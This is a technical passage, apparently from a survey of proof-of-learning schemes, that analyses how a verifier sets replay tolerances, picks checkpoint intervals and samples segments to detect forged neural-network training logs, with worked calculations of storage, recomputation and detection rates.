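There is direct evidence that training can amplify small differences, depending on the learning rate. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) trains pairs of nearly identical small networks to recognize handwritten digits and estimates each pair's Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of exponential separation. An exponent of 0.01 per step means that the distance grows by about 1% a step. No starting point led to exponential separation at low learning rates, but virtually all did at high ones. Training reached 90% accuracy fastest near the learning rate at which separation became universal.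 *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes the same transition for networks of this type.

A prover who tunes the learning rate for speed might therefore choose one close to those at which replays diverge exponentially. But this result is for shallow networks trained by plain gradient descent, and it may not carry over to the networks in the proof-of-learning experiments.

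Evidence from a network much closer to those suggests that the growth is not steadily exponential. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, made two copies at a chosen point, slightly disturbed one, and trained both with identical batches and no hardware noise. The ℓ2 distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training. Its growth was also nearly the same for all sizes of disturbance, whereas in the linear recursion a disturbance ten times as large stays ten times as large.

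A short burst of very fast growth would reconcile these findings. If even a tiny disturbance grew within a few steps to a size at which the linear approximation fails, all disturbances would follow similar curves afterward, and the burst would be barely visible in a plot of 25,000 steps. Kwok and colleagues do not determine the mechanism. The burst would matter most to a verifier because it could fit entirely inside one segment.

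### The error depends on the stage of training

The entropy theorem assumes that every step has the same noise distribution. Fang and colleagues call this an oversimplification and object that it leads to a single tolerance for the whole run. To set the tightest tolerance, a verifier would need to know the noise distribution at each stage, and they call finding this distribution an open problem. The noise depends on the prover's hardware and software, and it is probably not equally strong in all directions. They argue that since training succeeds despite the noise, the noise should rarely be strong enough along the direction of an update to reverse the update.

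The recursion suggests several reasons for the larger errors that Zhang and colleagues found early in training. Gradients tend to shrink as the model fits its data, and their rounding errors tend to shrink too. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate, which scales down the gradient noise in each update and brings the multiplier 1 − ηh closer to 1. The curvature also changes, so the same noise may grow at one stage of training and fade at another.

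Kwok and colleagues chose the size of the disturbance themselves, so their experiment separates sensitivity from the amount of noise. They judged the outcome mainly by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two finished networks. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect after about 125 steps, only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10% of the scale of the initial weights to produce any barrier.

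In these runs, that early drop in sensitivity came while the learning rate was rising, which it did for the first 500 steps, so a falling learning rate can't have caused it. Longer warm-up and larger batches made training more stable, while the Adam optimizer and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, made it less stable.

In a proof-of-learning log, the most sensitive period would therefore fall within the first segment or two. If it lasts about 125 steps whatever the length of the run, the first segment would contain most of it at an interval of 100 steps. If it lasts 0.5% of the run, it would fill the whole first epoch of a 78,000-step run. Either way, the largest error in the log may come from a part of training that is unlike the rest. A curve of the largest error against k then shows the error of the worst segment at each interval, which may not match how the error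 grows from any one checkpoint.

The entropy theorem changes little under weaker assumptions. If the noise is independent but its distribution changes from step to step, the total entropy is still the sum of the entropies of the steps, though it isn't exactly proportional to the number of steps. The same change affects the growth of the distance far more, because noise from an early step passes through every later multiplication.

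### A measurement that would separate the patterns

Jia and colleagues' chart covers many values of k, but each point is a maximum over an entire run. Finding the growth law would require following the error from a fixed starting checkpoint. An experimenter could save the weights after, say, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 390 steps, replay the same steps once without interruption, and compare the replayed weights with the saved ones at each of those points. On a log-log plot, error that grows as √k gives a straight line with a slope of ½, and error proportional to k gives one with a slope of 1. Exponential growth curves upward, and error that has stopped growing gives a flat line.

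They would have to repeat this at several stages of training, including the first steps, the end of the first epoch, just before and after any drop in the learning rate, and the last epoch. Averaging over stages would combine errors that grow according to different laws.

Distinguishing a bias from independent noise takes repeated runs on both machines. The experimenter can run the same stretch of training ten times on the prover's GPU and ten times on the verifier's, average the final weights in each group, and measure the distance between the two averages. Averaging shrinks independent noise to about a third of its size but doesn't shrink a systematic difference between the machines. Twenty runs of 390 steps at each of five stages come to 39,000 steps, half as many as training ResNet-20 once.

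One training run wouldn't be enough to tell √k growth from linear growth, however. For 50-step segments on small convolutional networks, Nguyen and colleagues set tolerances at ten times the largest honest error, and these ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The largest honest error therefore ranged from 0.5% to 8.4% of the distance the weights moved in a segment, a 17-fold spread at a single interval across networks of different sizes and runs with different seeds. Going from 100 steps to 390 multiplies the error by about 2 if it grows as √k and by 3.9 if it grows linearly. Comparing one run logged every 100 steps with another logged every 390 could easily miss that difference.

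Amplification has to be tested separately, because noise that gets stronger over the segment could also make the error curve bend upward. Kwok and colleagues' method would work with far fewer training steps. The experimenter loads two copies of a logged checkpoint, turns on deterministic operations, and slightly disturbs one copy once, before training. Both copies then train on the same GPU for a few hundred steps. No other noise enters, so if the distance between the copies grows, training is amplifying the disturbance.

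## How wide must the tolerance be at a given interval?

The reproduction error of an honest replay at a given interval depends on the network, the stage of training and the machines, so a verifier can't calculate the tolerance from the interval k alone. It has to measure the error in honest replays and add a margin for cases it didn't measure.

### The original rule

Jia and colleagues put the tolerance δ above the largest honest error and below the reference distance. For ResNet-20 with 100-step segments, δ can therefore be anywhere from 0.033 to 1 on the normalized ℓ2 scale. They suggest choosing δ by averaging the sizes of a few gradient updates during training.

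It isn't clear whether an update here means one step or one whole segment, and neither reading gives a good tolerance. A tolerance based on single steps would stay the same as k grew, but the largest honest error for ResNet-20 is 33 times as large after 100 steps as after one. The average movement over a segment does change with k, but it is a very generous tolerance. If a prover logged the same checkpoint twice, the error would equal the distance the weights moved in the replay, so the verifier would accept the repeated checkpoint wherever that movement was below average.

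The reference distance d_ref is too high an upper limit for the tolerance δ. The weights may move only a small fraction of d_ref in one segment, and any δ larger than that movement lets the segment pass verification with no training.

### Rare failures multiply

The verifier rejects a log if any replayed segment fails. Jia and colleagues treat the segments as independent, so if each honest segment passes with probability p and the verifier replays m of them, the log passes with probability p^m. With p = 0.999 and m = 200, this is about 0.82, so the verifier would reject almost one honest log in five.

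| Probability that one honest segment passes | 10 segments | 200 segments | 1,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In a 200-epoch run, a verifier checks 200 segments by replaying one per epoch, or 1,000 by replaying five. If the verifier replays the entire log, the number of segments depends on the checkpoint interval. A run of 78,000 steps has 200 segments at k = 390 and 780 at k = 100. If each honest segment passes with probability p = 0.999, the shorter interval lowers an honest log's chance of passing from 0.82 to 0.46. A shorter interval reduces the honest error in each segment but adds more segments in which that error can exceed the tolerance.

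To accept 99% of honest logs at m = 200, the verifier needs a failure rate of at most about one in 20,000 segments. If none of n trials fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so the verifier would need 60,000 honest replays without a failure to confirm this rate. At 100 steps each, that comes to 6 million steps, or 77 complete training runs. A verifier with less computing power has to take the largest error from a much smaller sample and guess how much margin to add.

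If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own log, so the logs' chances of passing are also multiplied together. Three logs that each have a 0.82 chance of passing have a 0.55 chance of all passing. Jia and colleagues list this as a limitation for long chains of models built on one another.

Independence is a strong assumption, because many segments of a prover's log may fail together if the prover's GPU rounds differently from the verifier's. Other provers then pass more often than p^m suggests. A second replay helps a great deal when failures come from random timing in the replay. If each replay independently has a 0.001 chance of failing, both fail for about one segment in a million, and an honest log passes a 200-segment check with probability 0.9998. A second replay doesn't help if the unusual rounding happened in the prover's run, because the log stays the same.

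*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a scheme for checking privacy-preserving training. A verifier running in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, recomputes individual steps in 32-bit arithmetic. If the discrepancy is unusually large, it recomputes the step in 64-bit arithmetic before deciding. Smaller discrepancies count against a cumulative budget, and the verifier aborts once the total exceeds it. A prover who stayed just under the threshold on every checked step would soon use up the budget, while honest runs would use only a small part of it.

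### The smallest and largest workable tolerance

The verifier wants to accept nearly all honest segments and very few false ones. Fang and colleagues prove that each of these demands sets a limit on δ. They state the results for updates from a given checkpoint. Let g be an honest update, which varies because of hardware noise, and ḡ the average honest update. Let ĝ be a false update, drawn from some assumed distribution. For a distance d:

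- The smallest tolerance is the lowest δ at which P(d(g, ḡ) ≤ δ) = τ, where τ is the share of honest updates the verifier must accept. Any lower δ accepts a smaller share.
- The largest tolerance is the highest δ at which P(d(ĝ, ḡ) ≤ δ) ≤ λ, where λ is the share of false updates the verifier can afford to accept. Any higher δ accepts a larger share.

Suppose the verifier requires τ = 99.9% and λ = 1% and has 1,000 honest and 1,000 false examples. Then δ must be at least the 999th-smallest honest error and less than the 11th-smallest false error. If those errors are 0.02 and 0.05 respectively, δ can be anything from 0.02 up to but not including 0.05, and Fang and colleagues recommend the lower end. If the two values are swapped, no tolerance meets both requirements.

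A longer checkpoint interval k usually raises the smallest tolerance that accepts honest updates, because honest reproduction error grows with k. The largest tolerance that still rejects false updates may not rise as much. Once the smallest tolerance exceeds the largest, the verifier has to shorten the interval, relax one of these two requirements, or find a measure that better separates honest updates from false ones.

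The proofs show that these limits exist but don't give their values. As δ grows from zero, the share of updates within δ of the average rises continuously toward 1, so it must equal τ at some δ. Finding that δ requires the distribution of honest noise at that checkpoint, which the verifier doesn't know.

The verifier doesn't know ḡ either. The log contains one noisy update and the replay produces another. If the two have independent noise of equal strength, the distance between them is typically about 1.4 times the distance from either one to the average. If the prover's and verifier's machines have different averages, the mean of repeated replays on the verifier's machine will converge on that machine's average rather than the prover's.

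False updates are even harder to describe, because a cheating prover can choose them after learning how the check works. A tolerance that admits 1% of the false updates seen so far may admit all of those in a later attack. Fang and colleagues leave open how to construct the best tolerance and whether a cheating prover could still get past it.

A verifier could try to derive the tolerance from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. *TAO* (2025) does this for single operations in a neural network. In the standard model of rounding, each addition or multiplication has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, and these limits combine into a bound for the whole operation. Swapping in another neural network usually produces a discrepancy far outside the bound, but *TAO* also uses thresholds from measured error percentiles. For a training segment, a guaranteed bound would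 have to assume the worst amplification of every rounding error at each of the k steps, so it would soon be too wide to use.

### Fixed, staged and relative tolerances

A fixed tolerance has to cover the noisiest segment in the run. Honest errors tend to be largest early in training, so a fixed tolerance will be too loose for most later segments. The table compares three kinds of tolerance using invented numbers. The staged tolerance is 1.2 times the honest error measured at each stage, and the relative tolerance is 6% of the segment displacement, which is the distance between the weights at the start and end of a segment.

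| Stage | Segment displacement | Honest error | Fixed tolerance | Staged tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Late | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

In the late segment, the fixed tolerance is more than twice the distance the weights moved. The staged tolerance fits best, but the verifier needs honest measurements from every stage. The relative tolerance needs only one constant and still tightens as training slows.

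Su and colleagues set a boundary for each checkpoint interval and keep it fixed throughout training. They calibrate it by running the declared training on different GPUs and recording percentiles of the gradient differences, because a single number can obscure a large deviation in a few weights. Differences between honest runs are usually largest early in training, so a short early run is enough to calibrate a boundary that honest provers will pass later, although it will be looser than the later stages need.

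The false-rejection rate for honest training stayed below 0.5% with fixed settings across language, image and diffusion models on ten GPUs. Reusing a boundary with other datasets, input lengths, trained layers or verifier GPUs gave an average rate of 0.055% and a maximum of 1.1%. If 0.5% is the rate for one interval, an audit of ten intervals would reject about 5% of honest provers.

A verifier could also calibrate each segment separately by replaying it several times. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested this idea on the text outputs of an AI workflow, which vary from run to run much more than training steps do. The fixed threshold had to be wide enough for the noisiest output, so it was about seven times the median distance between honest outputs and caught only 2 of 29 fabricated answers.

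Alimoğlu's alternative compares the claimed output with five fresh ones and checks whether it is about as close to them as they are to each other. This caught 19 of the 29 without rejecting any honest output, while the best fixed threshold that also rejected none caught 9. With only three fresh outputs, the method rejected 3 of 15 honest ones, because three samples gave a poor estimate of the normal spread.

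In proof-of-learning, this method would multiply the replay work by about five and measure only the noise on the verifier's own machine. If that machine repeated the segment exactly, the spread would be zero, and the verifier would reject an honest prover's log from a GPU that rounds differently.

### Three ways to scale the tolerance

Fang and colleagues propose a relative rule. Let g be the logged update over a segment and g′ the replayed one. Both start from the same checkpoint, so the distance between them is the reproduction error. The verifier accepts the segment if

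‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the ℓ2 length of g and α is a constant. This limits direction as well as distance. Fang and colleagues prove that for any angle there is an α small enough to keep g and g′ within that angle of each other.

For α up to 2, the angle between the two updates must be less than 2 arcsin(α/2). That is about 6 degrees for α = 0.1, 29 degrees for α = 0.5 and 60 degrees for α = 1. At α = 1, the longer update must also be less than twice the length of the shorter one. For comparison, two unrelated updates in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights would be nearly at right angles.

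Fang and colleagues tested α = 1, and both kinds of false log in their experiment failed. To check that the rule wouldn't reject honest segments just because the weights barely moved, they trained a model honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller. It passed in all five runs. We would expect this if the noise comes from the gradient, since a smaller learning rate shrinks the update and its noise together.

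It is less clear whether honest segments with unusually large errors would pass the test. Zhang and colleagues' worst 100-step replay of ResNet-50 had an ℓ2 error of about 19, which is over 40% of the length of the trained network's weight vector. The replay would pass at α = 1 only if the logged and replayed updates were both longer than this error. The weights might move that far near the start of training, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

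Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the error by the average of the logged and replayed displacements. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the replayed displacement alone. Choi and colleagues require their ratio to stay below a tolerance with at least a chosen probability over the hardware noise. Each replay gives one draw from that noise, so estimating the probability requires several replays.

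The choice of denominator has little effect when the log and replay nearly agree, but a large one when they don't. In the table, the replay always moves the weights by 10, and any logged movement is in the same direction.

| Logged displacement | Error | Error ÷ shorter displacement | Error ÷ average displacement | Error ÷ replayed displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
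| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 10 | no finite value | 2 | 1 |

A tolerance of 0.6 would accept the middle row only if the verifier divides by the replayed displacement, so anyone who reports a relative tolerance needs to state its denominator.

Relative rules can also fail when some of the error doesn't shrink with the weights' movement. To save storage, Jia and colleagues save weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds a weight of 0.1 by up to 0.00003. Across ResNet-20's 270,000 weights, this produces an ℓ2 error of about 0.009 however little the weights move. If the weights move by only 0.02 in a late segment, this error alone is almost half that distance, so the verifier also needs a small absolute allowance.

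### Why displacement matters when k changes

Displacement grows in proportion to k if every step moves the weights in the same direction, but only as √k if the steps point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The reproduction error can grow faster or slower than the displacement, so a longer interval can make the error a larger or smaller share of it.

The table shows how many times larger error divided by displacement becomes when k rises from 100 to 390.

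| Growth of the error | Displacement grows as √k | Displacement grows as k |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| As √k | 1 | 0.5 |
| As k | 2 | 1 |
| Independent noise, amplified by 1% a step | about 10 | about 5 |

If error and displacement both grow as √k, the verifier can keep the same relative tolerance when the checkpoint interval k quadruples, although the absolute tolerance has to double. If amplification dominates, the relative tolerance has to be many times wider at the longer interval.

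The normalized errors from 2021 can't show which case applies, because they are divided by the same reference distance for every k. ResNet-20's largest error over 100 steps was 2.4 in ℓ2. If the weights moved by 24 during that segment, the error would be a tenth of the movement, and a tolerance just above it would be quite strict. The error would be almost half of the movement if the weights moved by only 5.

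### SciCheck's measured tolerances

In their SciCheck paper, Nguyen and colleagues give one of the few sets of tolerances calibrated on this relative scale. They trained three kinds of network at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights: a simple classifier for particle-physics data, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. All used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, and the provers trained for 25 epochs.

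The verifier first trains a separate model with the same settings and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in replays of that run. The tolerance is at least 0.0001, so it stays above zero even when those replays match exactly. The verifier then draws ten random 50-step segments from the prover's log and replays each one after restoring the weights, the optimizer's state and the state of any random image changes. The prover passes this check if the largest of the ten errors is below the tolerance.

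A second check compares statistics of the prover's gradients with the verifier's, but the replay accounted for most of the detection. Together, the two checks rejected every run in which the prover flipped the signs of gradients or trained on corrupted labels. They accepted 31% to 47% of runs in which the prover skipped the last tenth of training, 2% to 4% when it skipped three tenths, and none when it skipped half.

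The replay check rejected no honest runs of the simple classifier or the autoencoder. On the convolutional network, whose GPU operations don't repeat exactly, it rejected four of 135 honest runs (about 3%). The calibrated tolerance for that network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

A tenfold margin was therefore too small for some honest runs, whose errors were more than ten times the largest the verifier had seen. Three of the four rejections came at the middle size. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated those provers' training with the same seeds but new verifiers, in two separate experiments, the replay check rejected no honest runs. So the rejections depended partly on chance in the verifier's calibration, since a verifier whose own segments happened to replay well would set a tolerance too strict for other honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using several reference runs to make the false-rejection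 rate of the whole check more dependable.

At the other end of the range, the tolerance was loose enough to let an incomplete segment through. Of 45 convolutional runs with the last tenth of training missing, 22 passed the replay check. In 21 of these, none of the ten random draws landed on a skipped segment, so the tolerance was not the reason they passed. In the remaining run, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped. The prover had computed only 35 of that segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

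If the weights had moved in a straight line at constant speed, leaving out 15 of 50 steps would have produced an error of 0.30. Steps in unrelated directions would have produced an error of √(15/50), or 0.55, close to the observed 0.58. One segment is little evidence, but it suggests that displacement grew roughly as √k. On that assumption, and ignoring replay noise, a tolerance of 0.05 would reject a segment with a single step missing, while a tolerance of 0.84 would accept one with 35 missing. Both tolerances came from the same calibration rule and the same kind of network.

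These tolerances are fractions of the replayed displacement, whereas those of Jia and colleagues are fractions of the reference distance. If the weights move by 1% of the reference distance in a segment, a tolerance of 0.65 here equals 0.0065 on their scale. Comparing the raw numbers in that case would make SciCheck seem 100 times looser than it is.

The models were also tiny by current standards, and Nguyen and colleagues report no tests with the prover and verifier on different types of GPU. Calibration took most of the compute. Replaying ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the verifier first had to train a full-length reference model, so checking one submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the prover's model. In the experiments, each verifier spread the calibration compute over 60 submissions.

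## What does the interval cost in storage and recomputation?

Once the verifier has set a tolerance, a longer checkpoint interval k reduces the storage the prover needs but increases the computation the verifier needs for replay.

### Storage, replay and disclosed data

Take a run of T steps with S steps per epoch, so that it lasts E = T/S epochs, and let |W| be the size of one checkpoint. The costs in Jia and colleagues' scheme follow from these numbers:

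- The prover stores T/k checkpoints, which take up T|W|/k.
- The verifier replays Q segments of k steps in each epoch, which is a share Qk/S of the training.
- The verifier needs the training examples used in the replayed steps. In any one epoch, a given example has a chance Qk/S of being among them, so it escapes all E epochs with probability (1 − Qk/S)^E. The prover therefore has to disclose an expected share 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E of the dataset.

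A ResNet-20 checkpoint takes 1.08 MB, at four bytes for each of its roughly 270,000 weights. The table lists the storage and recomputation needed for a run with T = 78,000, S = 390 and Q = 1.

| k | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed | Share of training replayed | Share of data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 | 2.6% | 99% |
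| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 | 26% | 100% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% | 100% |

The number of checkpoints times the number of replayed steps is 15.6 million in every row, because k cancels out. Under this rule, the verifier can replay a tenth as many steps only if the prover stores ten times as many checkpoints.

Saving one checkpoint per epoch needs no extra storage, since people who train networks usually keep those checkpoints anyway. But each epoch then has only one segment, so a verifier who replays one segment per epoch repeats the whole run. Jia and colleagues wanted checking to take no more work than training, and any calibration would then exceed that limit.

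The data column matters if the dataset is private. A segment that lasts an epoch contains every training example, so replaying even one discloses the entire dataset. At k = 1, the 200 replayed steps use 25,600 images, about 20,000 of them distinct. When training uses each example only once, as with many language models, E is 1 and the share of the data that the prover discloses equals the share of training steps that the verifier replays.

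Some storage doesn't depend on k. The prover must store the order of the batches, unless the verifier can regenerate it from a seed. This is a list of about 10 million image numbers, or 40 MB at four bytes each. A prover who withholds the data until someone asks for it must also keep a copy, which is about 154 MB for CIFAR-10. Together, the list and the data take up nearly as much space as the weights stored at k = 390.

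If we could express storage and recomputation in the same unit, we could find the interval that minimizes their total. Suppose storing one checkpoint is equivalent to computing c training steps, and someone checks the log v times on average. The total, in training steps, is cT/k + vEQk, which is smallest at k = √(cS/(vQ)). With c, v and Q all equal to 1, that is about 20 steps for this run. If someone checks only one log in a hundred, with c and Q still 1, it is about 200. The calculation leaves out the tolerance, which is a reason to choose a shorter interval.

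### Largest updates or random draws

Under the original rule, the verifier replays the segments in which the weights moved furthest. Jia and colleagues reason that honest updates tend to be small, and that a forger's shortcuts are easier to detect in large updates. They tested the rule on a log that joins two honest runs. The forger trains a new network from random weights for a while, then switches to the stolen model and trains it for one more epoch. The only part of the log that isn't real training is the jump from one network to the other, which is about as long as the reference distance.

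At k = 1, the verifier can find the jump by replaying the largest update of each epoch, which takes 200 steps. Replaying 200 random steps would have only a 1 in 390 chance of including it. However, a prover who knows Q, the number of updates checked per epoch, can keep a false update from being checked by making sure the same epoch has Q larger honest ones.

The rule also requires data transfer that the formulas leave out. To find the largest updates, the verifier must read every checkpoint, so the prover has to send them all, which comes to 84 GB at k = 1. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next takes much less computation than training. If segments are drawn at random instead, the verifier needs only the two checkpoints at the ends of each one.

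Random draws work well when a substantial share of the log is false. If a share s of the segments is false, m draws all miss them with probability (1 − s)^m. To have a 95% chance of catching a log that is 10% false, the verifier needs 0.9^m ≤ 0.05. This gives m ≥ 28.4, or 29 segments, as Nguyen and colleagues also calculate.

The formula treats the draws as independent. Drawing without replacement is slightly more likely to catch a false segment, because each honest segment drawn raises the share of false ones among those left. With only 200 segments, 27 draws are enough.

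Replaying 29 segments costs 29k steps, however long the run is.

| k | Steps in 29 random segments | Share of training replayed | Share of data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.04% | 7% |
| 10 | 290 | 0.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 3.7% | almost 100% |
| 390 | 11,310 | 14.5% | 100% |

Checking 29 segments takes about a seventh of the work of replaying one segment from each of 200 epochs. It also makes an honest prover more likely to pass. If each honest segment passes with probability 0.999, an honest log passes a check of 29 segments with probability 0.97, compared with 0.82 for 200 segments.

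For 95% detection, the verifier needs roughly 3/s draws, where s is the false share of the log, so a log that is 1% false takes about 300 draws. The formula assumes that every false segment fails when the verifier replays it. If the tolerance is loose enough to let half of them through, a log that is 10% false needs 59 draws instead of 29. A longer interval can therefore increase recomputation both by lengthening each segment and by requiring a wider tolerance, which lets more false segments pass and so raises the number of draws needed.

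The prover must not learn the draws before committing to the log. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning and inference, warns that checks made during training can show a provider which parts the verifier rarely checks, and the provider can then put false work there.

Xia and colleagues tested a mixture of guided and random selection. The prover reports each step's loss and the size of its update, and the verifier ranks the steps by how unusual those numbers are. The verifier takes about 80% of its draws from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest at random from the remaining steps. Xia and colleagues altered known steps in 100-step fine-tuning runs of a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They calculated how many draws would give a 90% chance of hitting an altered step, then timed audits of an honest run with that many draws.

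| Alteration | Random draws needed | Guided draws needed | Change in audit time with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so most of the guided draws could not have found one. Guided selection also depends on the prover reporting its numbers honestly. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reports at altered steps with smoothed values in a longer run, guided selection needed 92 draws and random selection needed 74. The original rule is less vulnerable to false reports because the verifier computes the movements from the checkpoints.

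In the first row, guidance cut the draws by two thirds but the time by only half. To check one step, the verifier has to replay everything since the preceding checkpoint, and sometimes the interval before that as well. The stretches replayed for different draws can overlap, but Xia and colleagues' verifier replayed each one separately, so auditing every step in the 100-step run took 395 steps of replay.

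### One altered segment

A prover could make some alterations within a single segment, such as changing the weights once to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. If the verifier draws m of the N = T/k segments at random, it includes the altered one with probability m/N = mk/T. Since mk is the number of steps replayed, the chance of catching the alteration equals the share of the run replayed, whatever k is, and a 50% chance requires replaying half the run. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, replaying ten segments of 50 steps gave a chance of between 1.5% and 12%.

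A shorter interval helps when the false part covers many steps. Suppose the prover fakes 100 consecutive steps and the verifier replays 2,900 steps. At k = 100, if the faked steps fill exactly one segment, the verifier draws 29 segments and has a 3.7% chance of finding the faked one. At k = 1, the verifier can spread the same work over 2,900 separate steps and has a 98% chance of drawing at least one faked step.

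The prover can avoid this by making the whole change in one step. Xia and colleagues point out that later steps can be valid even when they start from a corrupted state, because the prover did compute them from that state. Only one segment is then false, whatever the interval. If the change is large, the verifier can find it with little computation by replaying the largest updates. This is a good reason to combine the two rules, and Jia and colleagues suggest adding some random checks to their rule.

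Sharing the work among verifiers is less effective if they choose stages independently, because their choices overlap. *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning scheme for blockchains, assigns each training task to a group of verifiers, who each pick stages of the run at random. If ten verifiers each replay 10% of a run, together they do as much work as training it again, but the chance that any of them replays a single altered stage is only 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If they divided the stages among themselves, one of them would be certain to replay it, but the check on each stage would then depend on one verifier's honesty.

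### Optimizer state, hashes and deletion

The 1.08 MB checkpoint contains only weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so saving its state at the same precision triples the checkpoint's size. At k = 10, the ResNet-20 log would grow from 8.4 GB to 25 GB. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the records for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, took 146 GB for every 2,048 training examples with plain gradient descent and 207 GB with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The total didn't triple because the paper's system also stores activations and gradients from inside the network, which take the same space with either optimizer.

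Training only a small set of added weights makes each checkpoint smaller, because the prover needs to store the original weights only once. Xia and colleagues' checkpoints for a model with 7 billion weights took about 61 MB each, including the optimizer state.

The prover can also avoid sending most of the log. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the prover publishes a hash of each checkpoint and sends the weights only when the verifier asks for them. For ResNet-20 at k = 1, this shrinks the published record from 84 GB to 2.5 MB. To check 29 random segments, the verifier then needs at most 58 checkpoints, or 63 MB. The prover still has to store all the weights.

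Jia and colleagues decided against using hashes in place of weights. If a replay differs from the logged weights in a single digit, its hash is completely different, so the verifier can't tell a tiny error from a large one. Publishing hashes as a commitment avoids this problem because the verifier uses the hash only to confirm that the prover has handed over the original checkpoint, then measures the distance between that checkpoint and the replay.

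Hashing takes time in proportion to the amount of data. It added at most 0.74% to the time for each step with Xia and colleagues' small fine-tuning states. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the full state of their 1.6-billion-weight model after every step, which took about six seconds and reduced training speed by 22%. They hashed on the host processor and expect to eliminate nearly all of this slowdown by moving the hashing to the GPUs.

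A prover can delete most checkpoints if the verifier draws segments during training. In SciCheck, the prover commits to an epoch's checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints outside those segments. This reduced peak storage 5- to 17-fold. For ResNet-20 at k = 10, the prover would hold one epoch of checkpoints plus the drawn segments, about 0.1 GB instead of 8.4 GB. But a second verifier who distrusts the first can't then choose different segments.

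Early draws can also reveal too much. If the total is fixed at 29, a prover who has seen all 29 knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with the same probability, so earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. The number of draws then varies from run to run and must average 30 instead of 29 to keep the 95% detection rate.

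*Trusting What You Cannot See* separates the storage interval from the segment length. The prover publishes a hash at the end of each short segment but saves only some of the checkpoints, and recomputes a missing one when the verifier requests it. For ResNet-20 with 10-step segments, keeping every tenth checkpoint would cut storage from 8.4 GB to 0.84 GB. The prover would have to recompute at most 90 steps to reach the start of a segment chosen for checking. The verifier would still replay only ten steps and could use the error tolerance for ten steps. This works only if the prover's machine can reproduce its own training bit for bit, because the recomputed checkpoint has to match the published hash.

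### 16-bit checkpoints

Saving weights in FP16, as Jia and colleagues did, halves the size of the log. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding changes a weight by at most one part in 2,048. It is less precise for extremely small weights, but their contribution to the error is negligible. The ℓ2 error over all weights is therefore at most 1/2,048 of the length of the weight vector. For the trained ResNet-20, whose weight vector has a length of 55.5, the error is at most 0.027, or about 0.0004 after dividing by the reference distance of 71.4.

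The rounding bound is about 40% of the honest error at k = 1, which is 0.001 on the same scale. Rounding affects a replay twice, because the verifier starts from rounded weights and compares the result with rounded weights. If training neither amplifies nor shrinks the starting error, the two roundings together contribute at most 0.0008. The typical effect is about 0.0002, because most weights lie closer to an FP16 value than the worst case assumes and the two roundings partly cancel.

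At k = 100 the honest error is 0.033, and even the doubled bound is only about 2% of that, so FP16 barely affects the tolerance. But it also saves only about 0.4 GB, compared with 42 GB at k = 1.

BF16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training, keeps only eight significant bits, which raises the bound for a single rounding to 0.003, three times the honest single-step error. Rounding Adam's averages to FP16 can be worse. One of them is an average of squared gradients, and FP16 rounds the square of a 0.0001 gradient to zero. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so a replay that starts with the average rounded to zero could take a far larger step than the original run.

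### The same sum for a language model

Donaghy and colleagues' OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights. During training, they kept the weights in BF16 and both Adam averages in 32-bit numbers, so a full checkpoint takes 10 bytes per weight, or 16.1 GB. The run lasted 80,957 steps.

| k | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps in 29 random segments | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,957 | 1,300 TB | 29 | 0.04% |
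| 10 | about 8,100 | 130 TB | 290 | 0.4% |
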